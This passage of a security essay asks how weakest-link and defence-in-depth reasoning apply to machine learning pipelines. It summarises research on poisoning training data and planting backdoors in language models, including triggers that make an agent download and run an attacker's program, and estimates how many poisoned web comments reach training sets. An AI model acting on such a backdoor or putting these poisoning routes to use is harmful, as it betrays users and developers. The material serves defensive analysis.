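# Why "secure the weakest link" and defence in depth are hard to apply to machine learning pipelines

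## The stages of a machine learning pipeline and the two principles

Security engineering is the design of systems to withstand deliberate attack. Two of its best-known rules of thumb are "secure the weakest link" and "practise defence in depth". Securing the weakest link means working first on the part of the system that an attacker would find easiest to get through. Defence in depth means using several different defences against the same attack, so that it succeeds only if all of them fail.

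Both principles come from conventional computer security, which deals with systems such as firewalls and databases and with passwords. People write the code that decides what those systems do, and other people can read it. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples and run a training program on them. The program produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system responds to new input. Anyone who can influence the examples, the training or the file of weights can influence the system's behaviour. Defenders therefore have to protect every step from collecting data through training to running the finished model, a chain that engineers call a pipeline, as well as the software and hardware it runs on.

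### A pipeline from data to service

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. Training a language model from scratch would cost too much, so the engineers download an open model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific collection of text. Some of that text comes from the web (tax guides, forum threads, software documentation) and some from customers' old support tickets. A script removes duplicates and spam, and contractors write sample answers for the model to learn from.

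The company owns too few suitable processors for this, so it rents machines from a cloud provider and installs the usual open-source training libraries on them. After training, staff run a set of tests on the model. If it scores well, engineers prepare it for use. It is still too big to run cheaply, so they quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits) and compile it (translate its operations into instructions suited to the chips that will run it). The company then serves the model, which means running it to answer requests, also called inference. Ordinary software surrounds the served model: a filter on incoming questions, another on outgoing answers, and a connection to customer accounts. The company also logs the conversations, picks out those that customers rated highly, and adds them to the data for the next round of fine-tuning, which makes the pipeline a loop.

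*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages, grouped into data, model, distribution and application. A new stage begins wherever there is a change in who can reach the material, what is exposed, or how people get access to it. Batzolis and colleagues therefore separate fine-tuning on sample answers from fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers. The two look like one job to an engineer, but different people supply the answers and the rankings, and a dishonest ranker can do different damage from a dishonest writer. They also put quantisation in a separate stage, since a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantised. Hostile feedback from users of the finished application, they note, can also travel back into the training data. They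 derived the 32 stages from earlier literature and measured nothing, so the criterion for separating stages is more useful than the exact number.

Poisoning is an attack that alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the weights directly. Backdoors are hard to detect because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If the accounting company's tests don't include the trigger, a model with a backdoor gets the same good scores as a clean one.

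In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the larger language models in their experiments did not take more poisoned documents to attack than the smaller ones. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount. The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

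Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a modest goal, because they could measure it without extra training. They also fine-tuned an existing open model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests, and saw the same pattern. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered. This is the accounting company's situation, or close to it. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors they studied, and they note that there is little good research on how easily an outsider could get samples into a fine-tuning set in practice.

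Attackers can also target parts of the pipeline other than the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists known attacks on every phase from design to deployment. It adds that the damage may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. The accounting company therefore also has to consider the security of the rented machines, the training libraries and the serving software.

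### The two rules in software security

The standard wording of both rules comes from *Building Secure Software* (2001), by the software security specialists John Viega and Gary McGraw. It lists ten principles, starting with these two. ADTmag's *What to do before hackers attack your program* (2002) quotes the book's version of the weakest-link rule as an approach that "identifies and strengthens weak links". For defence in depth, the book recommends "diverse defensive strategies", so that if one layer is inadequate, another prevents a full breach.

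McGraw and Viega had tried out these ideas a year earlier in *Software security principles* (2000), which begins with the old comparison of security to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. They argue that attackers take the path of least resistance and so will attack the parts that look weakest. A bank holds more money than a convenience store, but robbers are more likely to hold up the store because the bank has guards, cameras, bulletproof glass and a vault. Someone who owned both and could afford a few more guards should put them in the store.

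Their software example is encryption. Even a badly outdated cipher with short keys is seldom the easiest target. An attacker who wants to read encrypted traffic will usually look for a programming flaw in the computer at either end, and read the data before encryption or after decryption. Longer keys don't prevent this. Sometimes the weakest part is a person, since a caller who sounds upset may talk a help-desk employee into giving out a password.

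McGraw and Viega recommend carrying out a risk analysis, dealing with the most serious risk before the one that is easiest to fix, and moving on when another part becomes the bigger risk. In a later column for Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, they add that this could go on for ever, since perfect security is out of reach, and that it is reasonable to stop once every component is within an acceptable level of risk. The acceptable level is a business decision.

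McGraw and Viega return to the example of a bank to explain defence in depth. Cameras deter some robbers. A guard deals with those who ignore the cameras, and if the robbers shoot the guard, they still face bulletproof glass and locked doors. Behind the doors is a vault that can only be opened by two people who are rarely in the building together. McGraw and Viega concede that banks with all these measures still get robbed, but the measures together protect far better than any one of them alone.

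Both principles draw on older ideas. McGraw and his later colleagues trace the list of ten to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out design principles for guarding stored information against unauthorised use or modification. The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, French and German armies in the First World War dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet further lines behind it. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke similarly of "lines of defense": sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. By 1965 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission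 was using the term "defence in depth" for civilian reactors.

The nuclear version of defence in depth explicitly requires independent layers, which the software version only implies with the word "diverse". The NRC's *Defense in depth* defines the approach as "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", arranged so that nobody relies on a single layer, however robust. The arithmetic further down depends on the layers being independent.

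Teachers of software security still present the idea in much the same form. *Secure Design Principles* (2025), a chapter for students of secure programming, compares good security to an onion and praises engineers who wear both belt and braces. It also explains that weak links matter so much because an attacker has to find only one path into the system, while the defender has to cover every path.

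### From software to machine learning

In January 2020, McGraw, Figueroa and two colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security research group, applied all ten principles to machine learning in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. They first divided a generic system into nine components: raw data in the world, the assembly of datasets, the datasets themselves, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. They then listed 78 risks across these components and the system as a whole, with data poisoning near the top, and went through the principles one at a time.

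McGraw and colleagues' main point about the weakest link is that data matter at least as much as the learning mechanism. A conventional security review of the accounting company would start with its public chat window, where strangers can interact with the system. But if the training text comes from public web pages, strangers could have altered it months before the company had a system. McGraw and colleagues suggest thinking of data as money, and asking where it comes from, where it is kept, and whether counterfeits would help a thief. The defender should then look for the places where data are poorly protected. They also mention reused open-source code as a possible weakest link that a traditional review may miss.

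Ranking data first is expert judgement, and they describe themselves as going out on a limb in doing so. They had no experiments comparing the effort needed to attack different stages, and other specialists place the weakest link elsewhere. Their diagram is also slightly dated, as it has no separate boxes for the accounting company's quantising and compiling steps.

Their example of defence in depth concerns secrets in the training data. Suppose the company's support tickets contain customers' tax details. The obvious defence is to let only the training job read the tickets. But training builds some of their content into the weights, so a patient user may be able to extract tax details from the finished assistant by asking the right questions. McGraw and colleagues therefore propose removing the sensitive details before training, and also keeping a history of each user's queries so that the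 system can block revealing combinations. Of these three defences, only the last two protect against someone questioning the assistant, since that person doesn't need access to the tickets, so the number of controls in a pipeline is a poor measure of its depth.

Defence in depth also needs trust boundaries, which are points where somebody can check what passes from one component to another and refuse it. McGraw and colleagues warn that the logical boundaries of a pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, so anyone who wants a real one must build it separately. This is a safer guide than their remark a few pages earlier, in discussing depth, that components are "natural trust boundaries". The diagram of the company's pipeline has an arrow from "filter the data" to "train the model", but on the rented machine both steps may well run inside the same software container, under the same account.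 If the training program reads whatever files it finds in a folder, anyone who can write to that folder can bypass the filter.

### Links, layers and their arithmetic

The weakest-link rule applies to components whose protection does not overlap, whereas the combined protection of redundant measures can be far greater than that of any one of them. McGraw and Viega made this distinction in 2000 to explain why the two principles only seem to conflict, since adding parts should never help if a system is only as strong as its weakest part. The Berryville group repeated their explanation for machine learning twenty years later, almost word for word.

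Whether two defences overlap depends on the attack. In *Defense in Depth*, McGraw and Viega describe a firm with a firewall around its network that sends data between its servers unencrypted. If the firm encrypts that traffic, an intruder who gets through the firewall cannot read it, so the two measures are layers against eavesdropping. They add that the intruder would more likely break into one of the servers, where the data are stored unencrypted. Encrypting the traffic does not protect against that attack.

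The accounting company has a similar problem if it checks that the downloaded weights match a fingerprint published by their developer, and separately filters spam out of the web text. An attacker could plant a backdoor by swapping the model file, which the filter doesn't examine, or by poisoning a forum thread, which the fingerprint check doesn't cover. The two checks are therefore links, and the company's protection against this attacker is only as strong as the weaker one. Testing the model for hidden triggers after training would add a second layer of defence to both routes, provided the test works.

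Simple probability puts numbers on the difference. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the chances that an attacker gets through each of n defences. If getting through any one of them is enough, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, then

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Multiplying the chances that each stage's defence holds gives the chance that they all hold, and the attacker wins in all other cases. If each of five stages has a 2% chance of failing, the attacker's chance of winning is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

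If the attacker has to get through all of the defences, and they fail independently, then

risk = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Defence in depth is attractive because several mediocre defences can combine into a good one. If layers fail independently, two that each let through 10% of attacks together let through 1%, and a third such layer reduces that to 0.1%.

The formula for links also shows why it helps most to start with the weakest. Suppose one of the five stages has a 10% risk and the other four have 2% each. The total risk is about 17%. Halving the weakest stage's risk to 5% lowers the total to 12.4%, while halving the risk of one other stage to 1% lowers it only to 16.1%. However, the formula assumes an attacker who tries every stage. An attacker who has only one attempt and knows which stage is weakest succeeds with that stage's probability alone, so hardening any of the other four makes no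 difference. This is closer to what the image of a chain suggests.

Together, the two formulas suggest that one more check at the end of the pipeline reduces risk about as much as a second check at every stage. With the five stages at 2% again, a final check that catches nine in ten attacks, whichever stage they came through, lowers the risk from 9.6% to just under 1%. Giving each stage its own second check of the same quality would achieve almost the same figure, but would require five extra checks instead of one. A company with a limited budget will therefore prefer the single check at the end, which in the accounting company's case would probably be the test of the trained model or the filter on its answers.

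The weakest-link rule assumes that somebody can find the links, compare them and repair the worst, which is easy to overlook in the bank example. McGraw and Viega thought that finding them should be easy given a good risk analysis, and for a bank it probably is. The accounting company would have to compare the cost of editing a forum thread with the cost of bribing a contractor or breaking into a cloud provider, and it has no figures for any of these. Even if it concluded that the downloaded weights were the problem, it could not open the file and correct a faulty line, because weights are not lines of code.

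Working through a pipeline stage by stage assumes that each stage can pass or fail on its own, so that data which looked clean stays harmless after training and a model which passed its tests behaves the same way after quantising. The multiplication in the second formula holds only if the layers fail independently. If two layers at 10% miss exactly the same attacks, together they still let through 10%, so the second adds no protection. The formula also assumes that adding a layer leaves the p of every other layer unchanged. But two defences that both work by changing the same weights can interfere with each other, whereas a second guard at the bank does not make the vault easier to open.

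## Which part of the pipeline is the weakest link

Unlike a chain, a machine learning pipeline has different weakest links for different attackers. The weakest link is the part of the system through which a given attacker can most easily reach a given goal, taking into account the money, working time and expertise required and the risk of getting caught.

### Different attackers, different goals

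An attacker might want a copy of the accounting company's model, a backdoor in its assistant, or its customers' records.

Most of the model is public, so a thief who wants the weights needs to steal only what fine-tuning added, which is stored in a file on a rented machine. The easiest way to get that file is probably to use a leaked password for the cloud account. Editing forum threads would not help. The thief could also put thousands of questions to the assistant and train an imitation on its answers, but this is slower and gives only an approximate copy.

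To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to change the weights, not just read them. Forum threads that end up in the training data are an attractive way to do this, because anyone can post there without breaking into anything. If the attacker wants customer records instead, the obvious place to start is the chat window, since the company has connected the assistant to customer accounts. Telephoning the help desk may be simpler, though.

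The weakest link also depends on the attacker's position. A contractor who writes sample answers can put poisoned examples straight into the fine-tuning set with almost no effort, and an administrator at the cloud provider can copy the weights without stealing a password. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker by what they can reach, from people who can only send prompts to insiders with access to logs and settings. These kinds overlap, since someone may start as an ordinary user, poison a public web page, wait for the system to retrieve it, and use the resulting behaviour to gain further access.

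### Data or software

Specialists who name a single weakest link for machine learning in general tend to have a particular goal in mind, and they disagree partly because those goals differ.

McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute chose the data as the weakest link. Access controls usually protect stored data, but they are hardly feasible for data from public sources, so attackers can influence training text collected from them. McGraw and colleagues compare this to early attempts to generate random numbers for cryptography from events such as the arrival times of network packets. Attackers could influence those events too, so the numbers were not random enough to be safe.

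They also use "data" broadly, to include model parameters, test inputs and operational data as well as training examples. By that definition, an intruder who breaks into a server and replaces the weights has attacked the data. Most security engineers would call that an attack on the server, so the dispute is partly about what counts as data.

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020) expects most attackers to go through the ordinary software around the model. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier mistakes for a gun, and put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a speed limit sign. Schneier points out that somebody who hacked into the system could swap the labels "gun" and "turtle". That would be far easier than making an object that fools the classifier, and it would work even if the model could not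 be fooled by such objects.

He bases this on the history of cryptography, in which attackers have mostly bypassed the encryption, as McGraw and Viega also observed. Similarly, an attacker could steal a model through carefully chosen queries, but hacking the computer that stores it is easier.

Schneier still wants engineers to secure the model, again by analogy with encryption. Hackers have to break into computers one at a time, which takes skilled labour, so even the US National Security Agency has to choose its targets. Someone who can break the encryption can collect everybody's traffic and decrypt it later. Attacks on models fall between the two. The attacker sends the system inputs, as its owner intended people to do, which is safer for the attacker than breaking in and may work on more targets at once.

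He admits that the analogy is limited because machine learning is much less mathematically sound than cryptography. His forecast that the surrounding software will be the weakest link also assumes that machine learning security will mature as cryptography did. His examples concern finished models, where an attacker chooses between a clever attack and a break-in, but poisoning a public web page requires neither.

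*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what attackers actually do. The title refers to the standard academic method of fooling a model, which involves calculating how small changes to an input would alter the output. In August 2022, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

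They then studied a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to spot phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that someone might have designed to fool it. The tricks were crude. Of the 100 pages, 25 altered the company's name in the logo, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it, and a few had neither a logo nor a name.

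Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that no attacker used gradients. Their sample also leaves out every page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which is where the best attacks would be. Still, an attacker who can get through with a blurred logo has little reason to do anything harder. They quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says that building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious signature takes more resources than the calculation behind such an attack.

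*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is similarly sceptical about supposedly real-world attacks, most of them catalogued by the research organisation MITRE. In some, a real attacker would have gained nothing worthwhile, and in others academics attacked a live system without malice.

The case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues all concern fooling a finished model, so they offer little evidence about poisoning, which would leave no trace in a phishing detector's logs. Schneier's answer looks right for stealing the accounting company's weights. Crude rewording is probably the easiest way to get a forbidden question past the company's input filter. The Berryville Institute's answer is most plausible for planting a backdoor, if poisoning is as easy as it looks.

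### The cost of poisoning web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to alter large datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an address whose registration has lapsed and change what appears there. Others use periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so an edit made just before a snapshot enters the dataset even if volunteers soon correct the page. The conference reviewers concluded that an attacker could poison a substantial fraction of a dataset at reasonable cost, and the estimate for Wikipedia was up to 6.5% of its text. These estimates are now several years old, and the paper also proposes inexpensive defences.

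A team at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the 250-document result in October 2025. In 2020, the Berryville Institute had advised engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. On the new evidence, they should instead consider how many documents an attacker could control.

Souly and colleagues have good but limited evidence that the number of poisoned samples decides the outcome of a poisoning attack. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents. They found the same result with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German.

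Apart from the modest goal, the main limitation is that Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish effect straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They did not find out whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a much more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion weights) did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking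 file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

In this experiment 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, roughly 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents in a single training run with the rare string, and the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time. They did not test the file path with so few. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one particular goal, and a goal that is valuable to an attacker may require far more documents.

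The poisoned documents also have to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public crawl of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they planted survived conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality text. The chance of a comment on a random page reaching the training data is therefore

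0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But Hu and colleagues' main experiment used 500,000 poisoned documents, which would take more than 350 million pages.

Even 190,000 may be too low, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but left about two thirds of the planted false claims.

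The 2026 experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues' attack with the file-path trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time on a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival, and found that larger models lost more of the bias in post-training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger, but neither team tested that. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) covers attacks meant only to make a model worse overall. It relates the damage to the percentage of corrupted text, and larger models were again more sensitive.

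Most of this evidence concerns attacks on whoever trains the base model. The accounting company's own fine-tuning set is much smaller, and a few hundred samples might be enough to poison it, but the attacker would have to guess which forum threads the company will collect. Poisoning is therefore probably easy for a patient attacker who doesn't mind which model picks up the text, though the results are much less predictable if the attacker is targeting this company.

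### Working out the attacker's costs

Suppose that planting a backdoor costs an attacker 1 through the data, 5 through a dependency (an outside software package that the training code relies on) and 20 through an insider. An attacker who can choose freely pays the lowest of these:

cost of attack = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

If the company improves its data checks enough to raise the first figure from 1 to 50, the attacker switches to the dependency, which costs 5. Only the first 4 units of that increase make the attack more expensive, and the other 45 are wasted. Raising the data and dependency figures to 20 each would have raised the attacker's cost to 20, possibly for less of the company's money. A cost of 5 will deter an attacker who expects to gain 4 from the backdoor, but not one who expects to gain 10.

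Realistic figures of this kind are scarce. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences, and 27% of them did not mention costs. According to their slides for a talk on this work, only three papers gave an amount in dollars and none counted human effort.

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the winners were two people who submitted their last solution on day 42, the final day, while the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, probably with a script and little human work.

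Learned components are also hard to assess because the effort needed to backdoor a model depends on how it will respond to data it hasn't yet seen, and for now the way to find out is to train models and test them. The 2025 study used 72 models to establish roughly how much effort it takes to make a model produce gibberish, but the work of Hu and colleagues shows that this result is little help in predicting the effort needed for other goals. The effort also changes whenever defenders adjust the pipeline. If the filters in the estimate by Graf and colleagues had let through half as many comments, the attacker would have had to try twice as many pages.

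The formula also assumes that each attacker uses one route, when a combination may take less effort. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of four attacks on finished image classifiers. One of them, attribute inference, uses a model to guess something about a picture that the developer never meant the model to reveal, such as a person's ethnicity. Another, property inference, estimates a characteristic of the whole training set, such as the ratio of men to women.

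In one of Liu and colleagues' main experiments, attribute inference alone was right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.4% when they ran property inference first and used the result to choose a balanced set of examples for the attribute attack. Other combinations helped less. Using property inference to assist an attack that guesses whether a particular picture was in the training data raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 66.9%.

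Liu and colleagues left out backdoors and model theft, so their percentages don't apply to the accounting company, although one attack could make another easier there too. Suppose one step costs the attacker 2 and achieves nothing by itself, while another costs 30 alone but only 2 after the first. Together they cost 4, which is less than the 5 needed to attack the dependency, but a list of single links would not include the combination. For example, a backdoor that only makes the assistant talk nonsense is a nuisance, but if the assistant can look up customer accounts, a backdoor might expose other people's records.

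Hashemi Natanzi and Tang believe that many real attacks are combinations like this. In their example, an assistant retrieves a poisoned document whose hidden instructions make the assistant reveal its confidential prompt and then misuse a tool that has too many privileges. A defender would therefore have to assess sequences of steps as well as single ones. The 32 stages that Batzolis and colleagues list already allow 496 pairs.

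### Waiting for attackers to reveal the weak link

A defender who cannot rank the links in advance could wait and see which one attackers use. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) summarises an economic model, first presented in 2009, in which this can be the rational choice. The defender faces several possible threats and can buy a defence against each at a known price. The attacker knows the true cost of every attack, but the defender can only estimate it. In each round the defender decides which defences to buy, and the attacker then uses the cheapest route still open if it is profitable.

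British payment cards illustrate the model. When banks introduced chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected. But criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases without a physical card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began adding protection for online payments.

In the numerical example, an asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender faces 25 threats. The cheapest has an expected cost to the attacker of $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. Eleven threats therefore cost the attacker $25,000 or less, and a defender who knows the true costs buys eleven defences. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences later.

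| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With a little uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one who has only one chance to buy them, but gets a better return on security spending (52.8% against 31.2%) because less of the money goes on defences that turn out to be unnecessary. With a lot of uncertainty, the defender with only one chance buys none, because any particular defence is too likely to be the wrong one. The defender who can wait still buys a few and learns from attacks which others are needed.

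Waiting works in this model because the defender sees each attack, knows which route it took, and can close that route before the next round. Backdoors can violate all three conditions. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for clean ones, and never ran the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests. Unless a later check finds the backdoor, the defender learns nothing until somebody uses the trigger. Even then, the defender may not know whether the backdoor came through the data, a dependency or an insider. Closing the route also does not repair the model, which may need retraining.

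A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let D be the cost of a defence, q the chance that attackers will use the route it protects, L the loss per month while an attack continues, d the chance each month that the defender notices, and R the cost of repairing the damage. An attack then lasts 1/d months on average, so

expected cost of waiting = q × (L/d + D + R)

Suppose the defence costs 10, q is 0.3 and L is 2. If the defender notices every attack within a month and repairs cost nothing, waiting costs 0.3 × (2 + 10) = 3.6, much less than paying 10 now. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each month, an attack lasts 20 months on average. With retraining at 20, waiting then costs 0.3 × (40 + 10 + 20) = 21, so it is better to pay for the defence at the start. These numbers are invented, but a low chance of detection would also make waiting more expensive with realistic ones.

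Böhme and Moore found that when uncertainty is moderate, large upfront costs lead a defender who can wait to invest more at the start. They note that their model leaves out harm to other people. A company that publishes a machine learning model with a backdoor passes much of the harm on to everyone who builds on it, so delaying investment in security may benefit the company even when it hurts users.

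The accounting company can reasonably wait for some attacks before defending against them. If users find a wording that gets past the question filter, the attack will probably show up in the logs, and an engineer can change the filter the same day. For its training data, the company is more like the defender who has only one chance to buy defences, because later rounds may bring no new information. In the table, that defender buys more defences than the other defender when uncertainty is low and none when it is high.

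The company would therefore benefit from reducing its uncertainty before it trains anything. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work before release, which it treats as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs. The accounting company could add harmless test samples to a copy of its fine-tuning data, then count how many its filters miss and how many it takes to change the model's behaviour. That would give it a rough figure for the data route, but not for the dependency or the insider.

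## Weak links that the defender does not own or cannot verify

The accounting company might learn from planting test samples that forum threads are an easy way into its model, but it couldn't make the forum more secure because somebody else runs it. McGraw and Viega's advice about guards was for someone who owned both the bank and the convenience store. In a machine learning pipeline, the organisation that finds the weakest link often depends on another organisation to strengthen it.

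### Who controls each part

The forum's moderators decide who may post, and the publishers of the tax guides can change a page at any time. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats every outside data source as a dependency that can change without notice or a new version number. The accounting company can filter what it collects, keep dated copies, or stop using a site.

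The contractors who write sample answers may work through an agency, which vets them and manages their accounts. Volunteers and other firms maintain the training libraries, which rely on packages that the company has never heard of. The open model came from a developer through a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. Only the developer knows how the training went, and the hub decides which files to accept. The cloud provider controls the physical machines and some of the software closest to the hardware.

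In most of these cases, the company can change suppliers more easily than it can improve its current one, but to do so it needs some way to tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

### How much outside software there is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured the software in a typical AI system. With help from a language model, they listed open-source projects for each job that such a system needs done, such as scheduling training runs or storing finished models. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version. The final list had 48 projects.

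These 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With their own dependencies included, these come to 11,508 packages and add another 309 million lines, for a total of roughly 392 million. Engineers who choose these projects therefore also bring in nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects themselves.

The accounting company would use far fewer than 48 projects, but the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code and software that loads only when a program runs, such as graphics drivers. Lines of code also measure how much code must be trusted, but are a poor guide to how likely any of it is to be malicious. Still, small risks add up over so many packages. If an attacker had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of taking over each of the 11,508 packages, the formula for links gives an 11% chance of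 at least one takeover per year.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI supply chains lack four properties that conventional supply chains have mechanisms to provide. They measured only the size of the software, so they support this claim with reasoning and examples.

The first is verifiability, which means that an outsider can establish that a file is what its producer claims.

Versioning means fixing a whole system at a set of versions that work together, so that it can be restored later. Package managers do this for code. But if the company's fine-tuning produced an adapter, a small file of extra weights, the adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, and package managers do not track that restriction. If the company instead rented a model over the internet, the provider could replace it without warning, and the company could not restore the old one.

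Observability means noticing that a system's behaviour has changed and finding the component responsible. Conventional programs tend to crash when a dependency breaks, whereas an AI system keeps giving plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an assistant whose answers get worse during a fortnight in which one team rebuilds its document index, another tightens its output filter and a third edits its instructions. Speed and error rates look normal, so nobody can tell which change caused the decline.

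Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything that people later made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software tracked which models were derived from the dataset.

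Two of these gaps affect the earlier calculation of the cost of waiting for an attack. Poor observability lowers d, the chance each month that the defender notices, and poor traceability raises R, the cost of repairing the damage.

### What a signature proves

A producer signs a file by computing a fingerprint of its contents and encoding that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the file has not changed since signing. Like the accounting company's fingerprint check, this exposes a swapped file, but it doesn't show what was in the file when the producer signed it.

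For conventional software, reproducible builds fill much of that gap. The producer publishes the source code and a description of the build environment, arranged so that the same source always gives the same program, bit for bit. An independent party repeats the build and compares the fingerprints of the two programs. If they differ, somebody has tampered with one of the builds. Otherwise, the program comes from the published source, which people can read.

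Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artefacts, such as weights, whose behaviour people cannot work out from the contents. There are also proofs that inspecting weights can miss a backdoor.

Repeating the training isn't a conclusive check either, because computers round the results of their arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors run thousands of such additions in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. The small differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure can end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

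An attacker who controls the developer's training machines can add a backdoor to the model, and the developer will sign it unknowingly. Repeating the training on clean machines and comparing the models' fingerprints would not reveal the backdoor, because the fingerprints would differ even without an attack.

### Attesting how a model was trained

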